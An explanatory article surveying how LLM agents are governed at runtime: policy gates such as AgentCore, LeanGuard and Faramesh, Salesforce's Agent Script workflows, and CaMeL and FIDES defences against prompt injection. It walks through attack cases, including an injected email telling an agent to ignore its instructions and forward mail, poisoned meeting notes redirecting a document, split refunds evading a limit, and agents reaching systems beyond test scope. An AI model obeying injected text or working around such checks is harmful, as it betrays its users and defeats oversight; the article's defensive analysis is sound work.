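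It is most useful when a rule changes. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An administrator then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. Adding a condition looks stricter. Write q for the quantity and L for "contains a limited edition":

- old rule: q ≥ 50 and not L
- new rule: q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)
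- allowed only by the new rule: L and 50 ≤ q ≤ 200

An order of 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount. The analysis classifies the discount rule as more permissive and an unchanged refund rule as equivalent. According to AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, AgentCore by default rejects a policy in which the analysis finds a fault, but administrators can turn this check off.

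None of this would catch the $500 mistake. The versions with `< 500` and `<= 500` both allow some refunds and deny others, so neither looks faulty. Comparing the two would expose the difference, but only if somebody had already written the correct one. AWS also lets customers describe a rule in plain English, has a language model draft the Cedar version, and sends any errors the analysis finds back for correction. AWS says this loop makes the drafts significantly more accurate but gives no figure.

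### Facts that the model supplies

AWS points out that the model supplies the arguments of a tool call but cannot alter the employee's role, which comes from a signed token.

Letting the model supply the refund amount does no harm, because that argument determines what the tool pays. If the model writes 499 to get under the limit, the customer receives $499. An order date, however, is a claim about the past, and the model can get it wrong. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the rule takes that date from the call's arguments. A model that misreads the date, or copies it from an attacker's message, can get a refund on a year-old order even when the permission check works correctly.

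The remedy is for the gate to look up such facts itself. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a research gate that does this. Before each decision, trusted software called an adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives the facts from it. In the paper's example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate refuses because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. A confirmation counts only for the exact action shown to the customer, and only once. The gate still depends on the adapter to report the database correctly, and on some way of turning a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a second language model produced that record and sometimes got it wrong.

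According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, an AgentCore rule can now depend on the score that a guardrail gives a request, such as how likely it is to contain an attack. The comparison with a threshold is exact, but the score is an estimate, so the rule can miss an attack.

### Rules about a sequence of calls

After the refusal, the agent might propose two refunds of $400. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it allows both, and the customer receives the $800.

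Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, considers checking each action in isolation the central weakness of existing permission systems. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential file and good reason to email people outside the company, but an email sent after reading the file can leak its contents. A check without the session's history cannot distinguish that email from an ordinary one. In Tallam's design, a "reasoning plane" evaluates each action against that history, and existing security software on four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) enforces the decision.

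The reasoning plane also tracks delegation. If an employee instructs a planning agent, which instructs a second agent, current engines usually identify only the last caller. Tallam would give that caller only the permissions that everyone in the chain shares, so an agent could never gain permissions through delegation. Tallam argues for these properties informally, measures only the core of the policy engine, and does not test the system on a live agent.

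In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of its Cedar policy language whose rules can refer to earlier calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). A rule can require that an event happened within a time window, count events, or add up a total. For example, a $500 limit on total refunds in a session would block a second $400 refund. Dogwood checks these conditions against a log and adds the result to the request before Cedar decides. Tallam calls feeding session state into a stateless engine "a correctness and performance pathology", and InfoQ does report that evaluation can slow down as the log grows. But Tallam's own proposal for adoption also wraps new logic around an existing policy language, so the two approaches may differ less than this criticism suggests.

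Such rules are easy to word incorrectly. Suppose a rule caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check, and the rule allows all three. If it adds up requested transfers, the total reaches $6,000 at the third, and the rule denies it. The two policies differ by a single word, according to InfoQ. LeanGuard avoids this error by recording a reservation before the tool runs, so actions still in progress count toward the total.

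Cedar's analysis tools do not work on conditions about past events, so a set of rules that includes such conditions loses the proofs described above. AWS's *Temporal policies* also limits each condition to 24 hours and one session. The software that calls the Gateway chooses the session's identifier, and a new session starts every count from zero. A rule such as "no second refund on one order" still needs the order records, because the second request may come a week later.

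Checking a log of calls misses some harmful sequences. *Tether* (2026) describes an agent that may read a data folder, write to a scratch folder and contact GitHub, and that combines these permissions to leak a list of servers. To block this in Dogwood, the rule writer would have to specify every intermediate copy of the file. If the agent works through a general command line, even one copy gets past the rule, because the rule cannot extract the file name from the command's text. Catching this leak requires rules that track the data as it moves.

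### One action in different forms

A rule about refunds applies only if the gate can identify a refund request. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) therefore converts every proposed action to a standard form first. In the paper's example, three requests to send the same email differ in the order of their fields, a trailing space and an empty extra field. Faramesh reduces them to the same text and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from it. A deterministic function then takes the standardised action, the policy version and a snapshot of the system's state, and allows the action, denies it or defers it to a human. In a test with 10,000 requests, every variant produced the same hash. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds on a single Apple M1 machine.

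The requests that Fatmi calls semantically equivalent differ only in formatting. An $800 store credit costs the shop about as much as an $800 refund, but cleaning up the formatting will not turn a request for one into a request for the other. Someone has to notice that both tools can spend the shop's money and write a rule for each.

Faramesh also denies or defers actions when something breaks, as it did in all 200 trials with timeouts or an emergency shutdown. A careless program can instead allow an action because of a failure. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the customer does *not* have a fraud warning, and the fraud database is down. The program finds no warning, treats "has a warning" as false, and allows the refund. LeanGuard avoids this by separating "false" from "could not be determined" and allowing a call only if every relevant part of the rule was evaluated without an error. However,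 this means that faults in the gate stop legitimate work. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped in one set of tests, 72 were stopped because of faults in its adapter.

### Answers other than yes and no

If the gate only refuses a call, the agent has to guess what to do next, and several designs give the gate more options. In AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. The shop might write a rule that is triggered by a refund, checks whether the amount is over $500 and, if it is, asks a person.

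The AgentSpec paper reports that the system prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with code-writing agents, removed all hazardous actions in household-robot tasks and kept self-driving vehicles fully compliant with the rules tested. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) places this work among studies at moderate risk of bias. Those studies have clear methods, but they use hand-picked benchmarks in few domains, and nobody has independently replicated them. The high figures may partly reflect rules that suit the test cases.

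The security non-profit OWASP has turned the same idea into a common interface. Its Agent Control Standard calls for hooks at fixed points in an agent's run, including just before a tool call. A separate component, the Guardian, can use these hooks to allow, deny, modify, escalate or defer an action. Mandl and colleagues observe that the standard does not determine where in a business process these controls belong. An organisation could therefore install every hook with a Guardian that approves every action.

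Modifying an action needs the most care of these options. A gate that cuts an $800 refund to $499 satisfies the rule, but the customer may have been owed $800. LeanGuard can search for a similar call and prove that the rules allow it. In a test on old refusals, it found a repair for 88 of the 252 that a changed argument could have fixed, with a median search time of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund back to the original payment method. Somebody must still define which changes preserve the customer's wishes, and the value of the proof depends on that definition.

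A simpler approach is to tell the agent which rule it broke. In LeanGuard's tests, agents given this feedback met the missing requirement and then completed the action after 9.1% of refusals, compared with 5.5% after refusals that gave no reason.

### What a proved gate achieved

LeanGuard's main result is a proof about the gate itself. Its policies have permits and forbids, as Cedar's do, and also requirements, which must hold whenever they apply. The gate allows a call exactly when

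(some permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no part fails with an error)

The rules can refer to past actions, for example by requiring that the agent looked up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues separately defined the meaning of such rules in a standard temporal logic, then proved that the program's verdict matches that definition for every possible history. The gate runs the same Lean code that the proofs cover, so it does not need random tests like Cedar's to check that a production program matches a model.

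The gate was tested with five open Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. Three policies with 45 rules covered 43 tools. Without the gate, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the gate, no such calls went through. The design almost guarantees this result, because the same policy is used both to block calls and to count violations.

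The other measurements are better evidence of the gate's value. A language model judge compared the runs with the original English policy and found a violation in 9.7% of runs without the gate and in 6.5% with the gate and feedback. Some of the remaining cases were the judge's errors. Others broke requirements missing from the formal policy, because Sankar and colleagues formalised only the parts that a check on tool calls can enforce. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with feedback, which could be due to chance, and to 68.9% when the gate refused calls without feedback, which was probably not due to chance.

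On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had permission to read but almost none to make changes, so the gate blocked legitimate changes along with malicious ones. On the telecoms tasks, which rarely required changes, agents completed about 75% of legitimate tasks with or without the gate, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The low attack rate on the other tasks shows the limits of what an agent with hardly any permissions can do, not that the gate can tell good changes from bad ones.

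### Routes around the gate

All of these results depend on complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the permission check. AgentCore's rules cover only calls that go through the Gateway, so an agent with its own database password could still delete the shop's orders. Replit's agent in effect had such a password. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached external systems outside the tests' intended scope.

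Faramesh also checks permission at the tool itself. When the gate allows an action, it issues a signed permit tied to that action's hash, the policy version and the state of the system. The program that runs the tool rejects any call without a valid permit, so knowing the tool's address is not enough to run it. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 direct calls failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a new action.

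Another of the paper's figures is hard to reconcile with these. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that were *executed* without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about 7 in 10,000 attempts were executed without a valid permit. The paper attributes the gap to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests, which suggests that the measure also counts some attempts that the tool rejected. The difference matters a good deal because the gate is meant to stop every attempt that lacks a valid permit.

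Checks on tool calls cannot prevent harm that an agent causes through its replies. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that aimed to cause harm this way succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. In the medical tasks, an agent could do harm without calling a tool by ignoring a patient's allergies in its answer.

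## Salesforce's Agent Script and fixed workflow graphs

An execution gate allows or refuses each action the model proposes. In a fixed workflow, code also decides which step comes next, and the model works only inside each step. Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, adopted this design for its agent product, Agentforce, in 2025.

Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a test from early that year in which a Salesforce engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email" to a refund agent. The agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared to pay. In the new design, a verification function must return success before the workflow can continue to a refund, so the refund no longer depends on the model's judgment of the customer's claim.

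### Six levels of control

An Agentforce agent consists of subagents. Each subagent has one job, such as order management, and a set of actions for doing it. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the product at Salesforce, describe six levels of control over an agent, each building on the ones before.

| Level | What the builder adds | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subagents and actions with short descriptions | Which subagent and action to use |
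| 2 | Written instructions | Whether to follow them |
| 3 | Company documents and data | How to use them in an answer |
| 4 | Variables, which store facts and can make an action unavailable | Which of the available actions to use |
| 5 | Actions that run several steps in a fixed order | When to start one, and with what input |
| 6 | Agent Script, which fixes parts of the agent's own decision process | Whatever the script leaves open |

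The example for level 4 is an agent that helps customers repair a device. It has to fetch the repair steps before going through them, but an instruction to "always" do so sometimes fails, so the builder adds two filters. The agent can fetch steps only while a variable called "Resolution Steps" is empty, and can guide the customer only once it is filled. The order then holds whatever the model writes. A third action empties the variable when the problem is solved, so that the agent can fetch steps for a second problem.

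Agent Script can run an action itself, whereas a filter can block an action but cannot make the model take one. Code in a `before_reasoning` block runs before the model, and code in an `after_reasoning` block runs after it. A builder can therefore ensure that an order lookup or a credit check at least starts, which a monitor of the kind Schneider analysed could not do.

### A return, step by step

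Kharrat and van Leuken also describe a shop that accepts returns for 30 days. The builder writes in ordinary English that the agent should check the age of the order, refuse the return if the order is too old, and otherwise ask about the condition of the item. Salesforce's software translates this into Agent Script, and the builder can switch to the code to read or edit it. In simplified form, the script might be:

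```
instructions: ->
  run @actions.look_up_order
    with order_id = @variables.order_id
    set @variables.order_age = @outputs.age_in_days
  if @variables.order_age > 30:
    | Explain that the shop cannot accept the return.
  else:
    | Ask about the condition of the item.
```

According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, an arrow (`->`) begins logic and a vertical bar (`|`) begins text for the model. The logic runs first and determines which text the model receives. For example, a script can check an order's age and, if the order is 40 days old, leave out the line about the item's condition.

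Suppose the shop adds the identity check from Mui's refund workflow and a refund at the end. Code and model then divide the work as follows:

| Step | Fixed by code | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of subagent | The list of subagents | Matching the customer's message to one of them |
| Identity | The verification function, and the rule that nothing follows without success | Asking for the email address and passing it on |
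| Age of the order | The lookup and the 30-day limit | Explaining the result |
| Condition of the item | Which step follows each answer | Deciding whether "it flickers sometimes" means faulty |
| Refund | Hiding the refund action until every condition holds | Calling the action and writing the reply |

The identity check is only as reliable as the source of the variable that records its result. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* distinguishes linked variables, which take their value from a source such as an action's output, from custom variables, which the agent can change. Builders can also let the model set a variable from what the customer says, which is reasonable for an order number because the lookup can check it. If they did this for a variable called `verified`, the engineer's sentence about the very verified email could work again, and the refund would follow a permitted path.

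### "A deterministic exit despite probabilistic internals"

Mui uses this phrase for a single step of the workflow. During the identity check, the model can ask for the email address in any wording or explain why the shop needs it. But the step can end only through an exit the builder has defined, and the function's result determines which one, so the same result always leads to the same next step. Two conversations with the same customer can still end differently, because the model influences what reaches the function.

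The design supports the claims of repeatable decisions and rule conformance for the order of steps, but not for what the agent tells the customer. In another of Kharrat and van Leuken's examples, a script approves loans automatically for VIP customers and starts a credit check for everyone else. They write that the model never gets the option to "hallucinate an approval" for an ordinary customer. The model cannot trigger the approval action for that customer, but it still writes the message and could say that the loan has been approved. Agentforce checks replies against the results of its actions before sending them, but it uses a language model to do so.

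Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" is acceptable in each step. Confirming a customer's identity should involve none, while a friendly request for an order number can be almost entirely subjective. Assessing the lamp's condition is harder to classify, because there is a right answer but the shop has no function that returns it.

Mui calls the approach neurosymbolic because "symbolic scaffolding" governs how the model's reasoning can affect the workflow. In Kautz's notation, it is close to Symbolic[Neuro]. The symbolic part is a flowchart with conditions, so it cannot prove that a refund was justified.

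### Why Salesforce moved this way

Salesforce's engineers give two reasons besides the failed identity check. The first is that agents lost track of their task. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph* (2025), Mui describes a home builder's agent helping a customer fill in a form. If the customer asks about the weather in Austin, the agent can forget the form. To fix this, Salesforce stored the agent's position in the process outside the conversation, in a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one state from a fixed list and moves between states by fixed rules.

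The other reason is that the alternatives were hard to maintain. Engineers who relied on prompts kept adding instructions without getting consistent behaviour, which Mui calls "doom-prompting". Older decision trees broke when customers phrased something unexpectedly and needed rewriting when the company added a product line.

The change drew wider attention in December 2025, when The Information published Holmes and McLaughlin's *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Salesforce called this framing an oversimplification.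 Salesforce says its agents use language models to understand what a customer wants and deterministic logic to carry out critical actions. That is compatible with Parulekar's remark, and Mui had written in October that "LLM reasoning alone cannot carry enterprise load."

Neither of Mui's articles gives error rates with and without the graph. The 2025 article claims "significant improvements" in case resolution and customer satisfaction on Salesforce's own help site, but it gives no numbers and attributes them to Agentforce as a whole. The figures in the 2026 article concern speed. Salesforce uses models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters to route requests, and many of those decisions take about 50 milliseconds.

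### Checking every path before deployment

Once the order of steps is in code, software can examine every path without running the model. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for four popular agent-building toolkits: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK. It does not support Agent Script. The program converts each workflow into a graph with nodes labeled by type, such as "tool", "model call" or "human", then searches the graph for defects.

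In one Agentproof example, an agent sorts incoming email, drafts replies and sends them. A developer adds a drafting step for ordinary messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so only urgent messages get replies. A runtime check would miss this until an ordinary message arrived. Agentproof finds it before deployment and prints the path to the dead end.

The program can also check rules about order. It turns a rule into an automaton that tracks what has happened so far, then explores every reachable combination of workflow step and automaton state. The largest case in the study had 24 combinations, from 12 steps and 2 states. In one workflow, this search found a missing human review that ten random runs had not exposed. The search treats every branch as possible, so it can also report violations on paths that never occur in practice.

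Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, which they give as 27%, and ten (55%) failed a rule that requires a human step. These figures don't measure how common such faults are, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose. Many of the ten failures are debatable, since some of the tasks carried little risk. The paper reports one false alarm and, leaving out the debatable cases, a precision of 0.75, which implies three clear violations and six debatable ones.

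Passing the human-approval rule may not mean much either, because the basic version checks only whether the graph contains a human step somewhere. A stricter, optional version checks that every path to a sensitive tool goes through one. For LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss one called "manager approval".

One of the paper's own rules shows how easily a specification can differ from what people intend. The "Deploy approval" rule, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval after deployment, though a company would presumably want it before. By the paper's definition, the rule is violated only if a second deployment happens before the approval, so a single deployment passes even if nobody ever approves it. None of the seven rule forms in Agentproof's language directly expresses "no deployment before approval", although the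 stricter human-step check can enforce it.

### Do fixed steps make runs repeatable?

Mandl and colleagues address this question in their October 2026 paper on non-determinism in deterministic processes. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its main example is a coding agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid international bank account numbers (IBANs). The exit check rejects one of three imagined runs for using an unapproved software library and accepts the other two, whose code differs. But if the check's conditions do not mention lowercase letters, one accepted version may allow them and the other refuse them. The check would then have applied the same rule to each run and still accepted two programs that behave differently.

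Mandl and colleagues cite measurements from Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*. Dhage gave two small open models two tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 contract clauses by keyword. Each task had four steps in a fixed order. The first set of controls combined a finite-state machine, one compulsory tool per step, and validation of each tool's output with a limited number of retries. A further control required the model to submit a plan in a fixed format before calling any tool. The table gives the share of 100 runs whose complete record matched the most common record.

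| Task and model | No controls | First set of controls | With fixed plan format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract, Qwen 7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma 27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract, Gemma 27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first set of controls made one case significantly better and two significantly worse, and the small gain in the fourth could be chance. Dhage traced the variation to the wording of the plans. For example, the measure counted "load_document" and "Load Document" as different. Successful runs without any controls already had nearly identical tool order, step order and final output, so a fixed sequence had little left to improve.

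The near-perfect scores in the last column partly reflect a change in what Dhage recorded. Once a plan passes the format check, the record contains a standard list of steps and tools instead of the model's own words. Since each task allows only one order, every accepted plan produces the same list. The abstract says that all four cases reached 1.000, but only three did in the results. In the fourth, two runs failed because the model did not call the required tool even after retries.

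Task success was already between 97% and 100% without the plan format. Together, the controls cut token use by 15–17% compared with no controls. They made Gemma 41–47% slower but Qwen 14–25% faster. Dhage did not test tasks that involved branching or required judgement, so the study does not measure how much these controls help an agent that has real choices to make.

### Requests that do not fit the graph

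Kharrat and van Leuken advise against using an agent for the kind of task in Dhage's study. They write that an ordinary program is better when the next steps are clear and fixed, because a language model only adds delay, cost and room for error. Agent Script is meant for processes where some steps are fixed and others require interpretation.

Designers still have to foresee which kinds of request will arrive. In one of Kharrat and van Leuken's examples, a customer asks about the warranty on a watch, but no subagent handles warranties, so the model picks order management as the closest match. This works because the agent looks up the order, finds two watches and asks which one the customer means. A request that fits nowhere goes to a hidden "Off Topic" subagent, which can reply but has no actions. Designers also have to plan for conversations that change direction. According to Salesforce's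 *Agent Script Reference*, a transition to another subagent is one-way, so they have to provide a route back if they want the customer to return to the earlier step.

A mistaken judgement within a step can be harder to notice than a request the workflow doesn't cover. If the model classifies a working lamp as faulty, the workflow proceeds to the refund as designed, and the log shows the correct sequence of steps.

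Even a correct sequence may not be what the user asked for. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a gate that tracked which steps of a task were complete. The gate blocked 63 tool calls, 62 of which would have repeated a finished step, but it still allowed 15 premature steps and 21 unrequested ones. When the user asked for a step whose prerequisites were missing, the agent carried out the prerequisites and then took the step. The gate allowed each call because its prerequisites were met when the agent made it.

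Mandl and colleagues would give the model more freedom when people can easily check its result and can undo the effect. With the refund for the flickering lamp, the shop cannot easily confirm the fault and may not get the money back. For such cases they recommend requiring human approval or not using a language model while the process is running.

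## CaMeL and the separation of the plan from untrusted text

A fixed workflow suits requests that its designers foresaw. An assistant with access to someone's email, files and calendar gets new kinds of request every day, so its designers can't write all the workflows in advance. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, has a language model write a complete new workflow for each request before the agent opens any email or file. Text the agent reads later can supply values to the workflow but cannot add steps to it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

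### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails about a project. An attacker has written in one of those emails that the agent should ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The agent is allowed to read and send email, so if the model follows those instructions, the attacker gets the message without breaking into anything.

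The attack works because the software joins the user's request and the email into one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably follow instructions in one part while treating the other only as data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

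Developers can train a model to resist such instructions, or put a filter in front of it. Willison considers even a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites an experiment in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them, even though the reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero. Permission rules limit the damage, but a rule that lets an agent send email does not distinguish an address the user typed from one the model copied from a hostile message.

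### Two models and a gap

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools. Its results are stored under names such as `$email-summary-1`, which the privileged model can use to have the software display a summary without receiving the summary's text. A hostile email may still manipulate the quarantined model, but that model cannot send anything.

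CaMeL's developers found a gap in this design. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. If an attacker has added a line to the notes instructing the quarantined model to return a different address, it may do so. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker's address.

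### Bob's request in CaMeL

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs a program line by line. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("latest")
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes,
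                           output_schema=EmailStr)
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes,
                           output_schema=str)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_document(file=document, recipient=address)
```

The model writes this plan from the request alone, so nothing in the notes can influence it. The label `EmailStr` restricts the quarantined model's first answer to the format of an email address, so the model cannot return new instructions there. An attacker's address would also fit that format.

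The interpreter then runs the program and attaches tags to every value, which the developers call capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their history. Suppose that everyone at the meeting can edit the notes, and that the document is open only to the user and Bob:

| Value | Origin | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that several people can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
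| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `name` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's drive, under a name taken from the notes | The user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy always allows reading the notes. It allows sending the document if the recipient is a known address or someone permitted to read it, and otherwise the software asks the user. An attacker's address fails both tests, so the program stops at the last line and shows the user where the document was about to be sent.

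Bob's real address comes from the same file and has the same tags. If the software has no other record of it, the user gets the same question about the real address and has to know Bob's address to answer it. The tags show where a value came from, but that is not enough to tell whether it is right.

The attacker could also change the document's name instead of the address. If the new name points to a payroll file that Bob isn't allowed to read, the policy stops the program. If Bob is allowed to read it, the program conforms to the rules but fails the task, because Bob gets the payroll file instead of the document he asked for.

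The split also improves privacy. Reading an address out of a file is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then sees the request but none of the user's files.

### How labels combine

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the same kinds of tag under the name of information-flow labels. If a text z draws on two texts x and y, its labels are

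readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may read one report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If the same groups could *edit* the reports, any of the four might have influenced the summary. A simpler way to track influence uses two labels, trusted and untrusted, and one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. By default, a language model's answer inherits the labels of everything in its input, because nobody can say precisely which parts affected it.

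FIDES checks two basic policies before tool calls. A call with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are based on trusted data. A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient may read that data. The second policy alone would not stop a prompt injection from causing an email to be sent, but it would limit the recipients to people already allowed to read the data.

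Labels of this sort can quickly leave an agent unable to act, because once a single web page has entered the conversation, everything the model proposes is untrusted. FIDES therefore stores a tool's result in a variable, hidden from the planning model, whenever showing it would make the conversation less trusted. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time, so the planning model can still use trusted results.

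Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text. A user might ask the agent to look through three emails and make a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can ask a quarantined model that may answer only yes or no, and show the planner the answer. A policy may allow that answer although it comes from untrusted text, because one bit is too short to contain an instruction. The sender of a hostile email can still change the answer from no to yes, and can choose the time and place of the meeting.

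### What the guarantee covers

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused properties. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under which conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted text cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch runs. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text provides control flow integrity. Data flow security depends on the labels and on the policies someone has written, and it is the property at issue in Bob's case.

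Even with both in place, the content of a message can be wrong. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that must send today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient or trigger a second email, but it can rewrite the schedule the boss receives. In a similar example from Costa and colleagues, an email causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could not forward a summary of outside email without asking the user.

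The guarantee also rests on assumptions about the surrounding software. Dongol lists seven for agents of this type. Among them, a trusted interpreter must run the plan, every read of untrusted text and every tool call must be checked (complete mediation), and a refused call must have no effect that the attacker can see. Attackers must also be unable to alter any input that counts as trusted, which rules out a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. The user's request counts as trusted, so if a user pastes text from an attacker's website into it, the privileged model reads the attack directly.

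Dongol points out that CaMeL's developers argued for its security from its design but did not prove it. Dongol therefore built small formal models of 25 agents and checked their security in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Each agent is compared with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent counts as secure if, whenever an injection lets the attacker tell two possible values of the user's data apart, some input to the imaginary agent would too. An assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore pass, because the attacker could get the calendar just by requesting a meeting.

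By this standard, the two-model pattern without tags is insecure, because the quarantined model can copy private notes into an answer that the plan sends out. Adding tags like CaMeL's makes it secure, but in Dongol's example only because the monitor blocks every reply, including the honest one.

A third version leaks information despite the tags, because they track what goes into a message but not why the plan chose that message. The quarantined model reads an outsider's email together with the user's private notes and answers a question. The plan then sends the outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both digits are public constants, so both pass the check. But an instruction in the email can make the answer depend on something in the notes, such as whether the user is looking for a new job, and the outsider learns this from the digit.

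CaMeL's STRICT mode is meant to close this channel by also giving values the tags of the conditions that controlled them. Dongol's verdicts cover only the NORMAL mode. Costa and colleagues accept the same gap in FIDES, and also leave out what an observer could learn from timing. They argue that closing the gap completely would in effect stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action once it had read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which offers a formally verified interpreter for such agents, reports further weaknesses in CaMeL's defences.

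People are the other weak point. As CaMeL's developers acknowledge, users have to write and maintain the policies, and a policy that lists a wrong address as known will let the attack through. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's permission system. Frequent approval requests also tire users, which is the problem AWS raised about approving every action.

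Security also depends on exactly what the user approves. In one of Dongol's models, the user approves a reply and the monitor allows one email. An injected instruction uses that approval first to send private data, so the user's own reply fails. Having the user approve the exact text and recipient prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data equals the approved reply.

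### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested most of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks. Costa and colleagues describe it as having 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four environments (office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack). An injection task is a goal that an attacker pursues through text planted in the agent's data. Testers combine each user task with every injection task from the same environment, and a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved the goal.

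In 2025, CaMeL's developers wrote that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) found that CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent. The developers of GAAP, a competing system, made that comparison.

The published FIDES results show where such losses arise. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without attacks. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

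| Environment | No defence | Labels and policies only | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Averaged over the four environments, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks, the agent with labels and policies 42%, and FIDES 50%. So hiding text in variables recovered about a fifth of the drop in completion rate caused by the policies. Travel is the exception because many travel tools may run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks, and there the variables mostly led GPT-4o to make mistakes. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled them better and raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on travel.

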